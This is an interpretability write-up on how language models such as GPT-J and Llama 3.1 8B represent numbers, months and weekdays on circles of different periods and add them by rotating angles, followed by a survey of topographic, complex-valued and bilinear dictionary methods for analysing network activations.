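In the image models, shifting a pattern of f cycles per pixel by v pixels advances its phase by 360°·f·v. Addition has the same form if a network places each number a at the angle 360°·a/T on a circle of period T, because adding b then advances the angle by 360°·b/T. For example, adding 2 on a circle of period 10 advances the angle by 72°, and moving a grating of 0.1 cycles per pixel by 2 pixels advances its phase by the same amount.

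Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such circles in three language models. In GPT-J, they fitted the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with a straight line and four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether the model uses the line and circles, they ran it on an addition problem and replaced the first number's activation with that of a different number. At the best layer, inserting the whole activation raised the score (logit) of the answer for the new number by 8.34. The fitted line and circles alone raised it by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09.

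They conclude that GPT-J adds like the hand of a clock. Attention heads bring both numbers to the last position of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. The exact step from two angles to their sum remained unknown. A fixed linear map cannot rotate one vector by an angle that depends on another, so the network needs products, as in

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

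Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that GPT-J uses identities of this kind but could not isolate the computation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, got closer in Llama 3.1 8B, where each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer left it at 86%. Each of the 28 writes to a circle with one particular period. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of them take one reading from each of the two inputs. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector at the right angle. For "four hours after 18:00", the angles work out as follows:

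| Period | Angle of 18 | Advance from adding 4 | Angle of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Circles with a higher frequency advance proportionally faster, as in a moving image. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers, which are 3.6° apart on a circle of period 100 but 180° apart on one of period 2. When the team switched off the two neurons for period 2, Llama became more likely to choose an answer next to the correct one.

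Months are more revealing because Llama already arranges them in a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama adds six months to August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 on the number circles, and later layers convert 14 into February. It does not rotate the month circle, although that would give the same answer. If January is at 30°, August is at 240°, and turning by 180° for six months leads to February at 60°.

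Their main evidence comes from taking the relevant part of the layer 18 activation from a question about months and inserting it into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases Llama then gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, and the insertion never made a month more likely. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The month circle could not have caused this difference, because 3 and 15 have the same angle on it. Even for questions that Llama answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the transplanted activation contained the correct sum in 63% of cases.

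The answers that were 100 too high resemble the aliasing of large movements in the image model. The team recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The team suggests that reasoning about months does not require Llama to represent the hundreds.

These results are consistent with the weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the day's name. Feucht and colleagues also found the concept's own circle at that position, where later layers can use it to identify the day in the prompt. At the end of the prompt, where Llama combines the day with the offset, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. So a network can store a feature on a circle and calculate with its value elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward steps, so the results may differ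 for other models or for questions about going back in time.

Other networks build curved features without anything like a rotation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) analyses how the language model Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. It reports that attention heads in the first layer each write along what looks like a single ray, and that the sum of these rays is a curve. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The phase advance in images follows from the geometry of a moving pattern, whereas in a network it is one of several possible methods, so an experiment has to establish whether the network uses it.

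### What interventions can test

Researchers judged the image models by their likelihood and their resemblance to recorded cells. Intervening on a network gives much stronger evidence that it uses a feature. But an intervention usually tests a subspace as a whole, and a subspace can affect the output without being a single feature.

Feucht and colleagues trained a search for the subspace that, when replaced, changes Llama's answer as their hypothesis predicts. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and plain addition. These were the largest sizes they tried, so the numbers do not measure the dimension of a feature. Inside those subspaces, separate groups of neurons write to the different circles, in directions at right angles to one another. The circles therefore look like several small features when judged by how Llama computes them.

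The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 belong together statistically. A number's position on the period-10 circle fixes its position on the other two, and all three are active whenever the network represents a number. A block-sparse dictionary could save index bits by merging them into one block, even though the network computes them separately.

Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the radius of the number circles tenfold to steer Llama's answers, and they infer that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. In GPT-J, the line and circles worked worse than nine principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so numbers seem to have further structure that the circles leave out.

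### Topographic and complex-valued dictionaries for activations

A few literature searches found no topographic or complex-valued dictionary trained on network activations, though either may exist. The gap is smaller for complex values, because Fel and colleagues' comparison included a block-sparse dictionary with blocks of two, which is a complex-valued dictionary written in real coordinates. Unlike the complex-valued image model, it has no term that favours slowly changing amplitudes and no second layer that learns how phases change together.

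An assumption about how features change over time could be useful for language. *Priors in Time* (2025) criticises SAEs for implicitly treating a feature's coefficients at successive positions in a text as independent, although the activations share many attributes over time. The slow-amplitude term instead assumes that a feature's amplitude changes slowly, which would suit a topic that persists over a paragraph better than a feature that appears for one word.

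*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) separates the internal representations of image classifiers into magnitude and phase. Replacing the magnitudes with generic ones preserved accuracy, while randomising the phases reduced it to chance. This phase differs from the angle inside a learned block, and it is not yet known whether the manifolds found with SAEs follow the same angular directions. The paper leaves networks with an explicit phase code to future work.

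*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to energy pooling. A bilinear unit multiplies linear functions of the activation, so, like an energy unit, it gives the same output for x and −x. One unit responded to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and 99% of its outputs were close to zero even though training included no sparsity penalty.

Most work on topography has rearranged the networks themselves. *TopoNets* (2025) places a layer's weights on a grid and adds a training term that makes the grid resemble a blurred copy of itself, so that neighbouring units get similar weights. *Beyond topography* (2025) finds that constraining the similarity of weights also brings units that are active together closer on the grid. Topographic ICA, by contrast, orders its filters only by their tendency to be active together.

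The individual units of a topographic network are not necessarily easier to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained vision transformers with the TopoNets loss term. This concentrated the computations behind the networks' outputs in fewer places, but did not make single neurons more likely to have a single meaning.

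The closest proposal for a dictionary is in *From Messy Shelves to Master Librarians*, a forum post by Li, Baker and colleagues (2025) that examines groups of similar directions in language-model activations. They plan to build block-structured and graph-Laplacian priors into SAEs. A graph-Laplacian prior penalises differences between the coefficients of linked vectors, much as correlated topographic analysis does for neighbours on its ring. It would therefore favour neighbours with similar signed values, not just similar energy.
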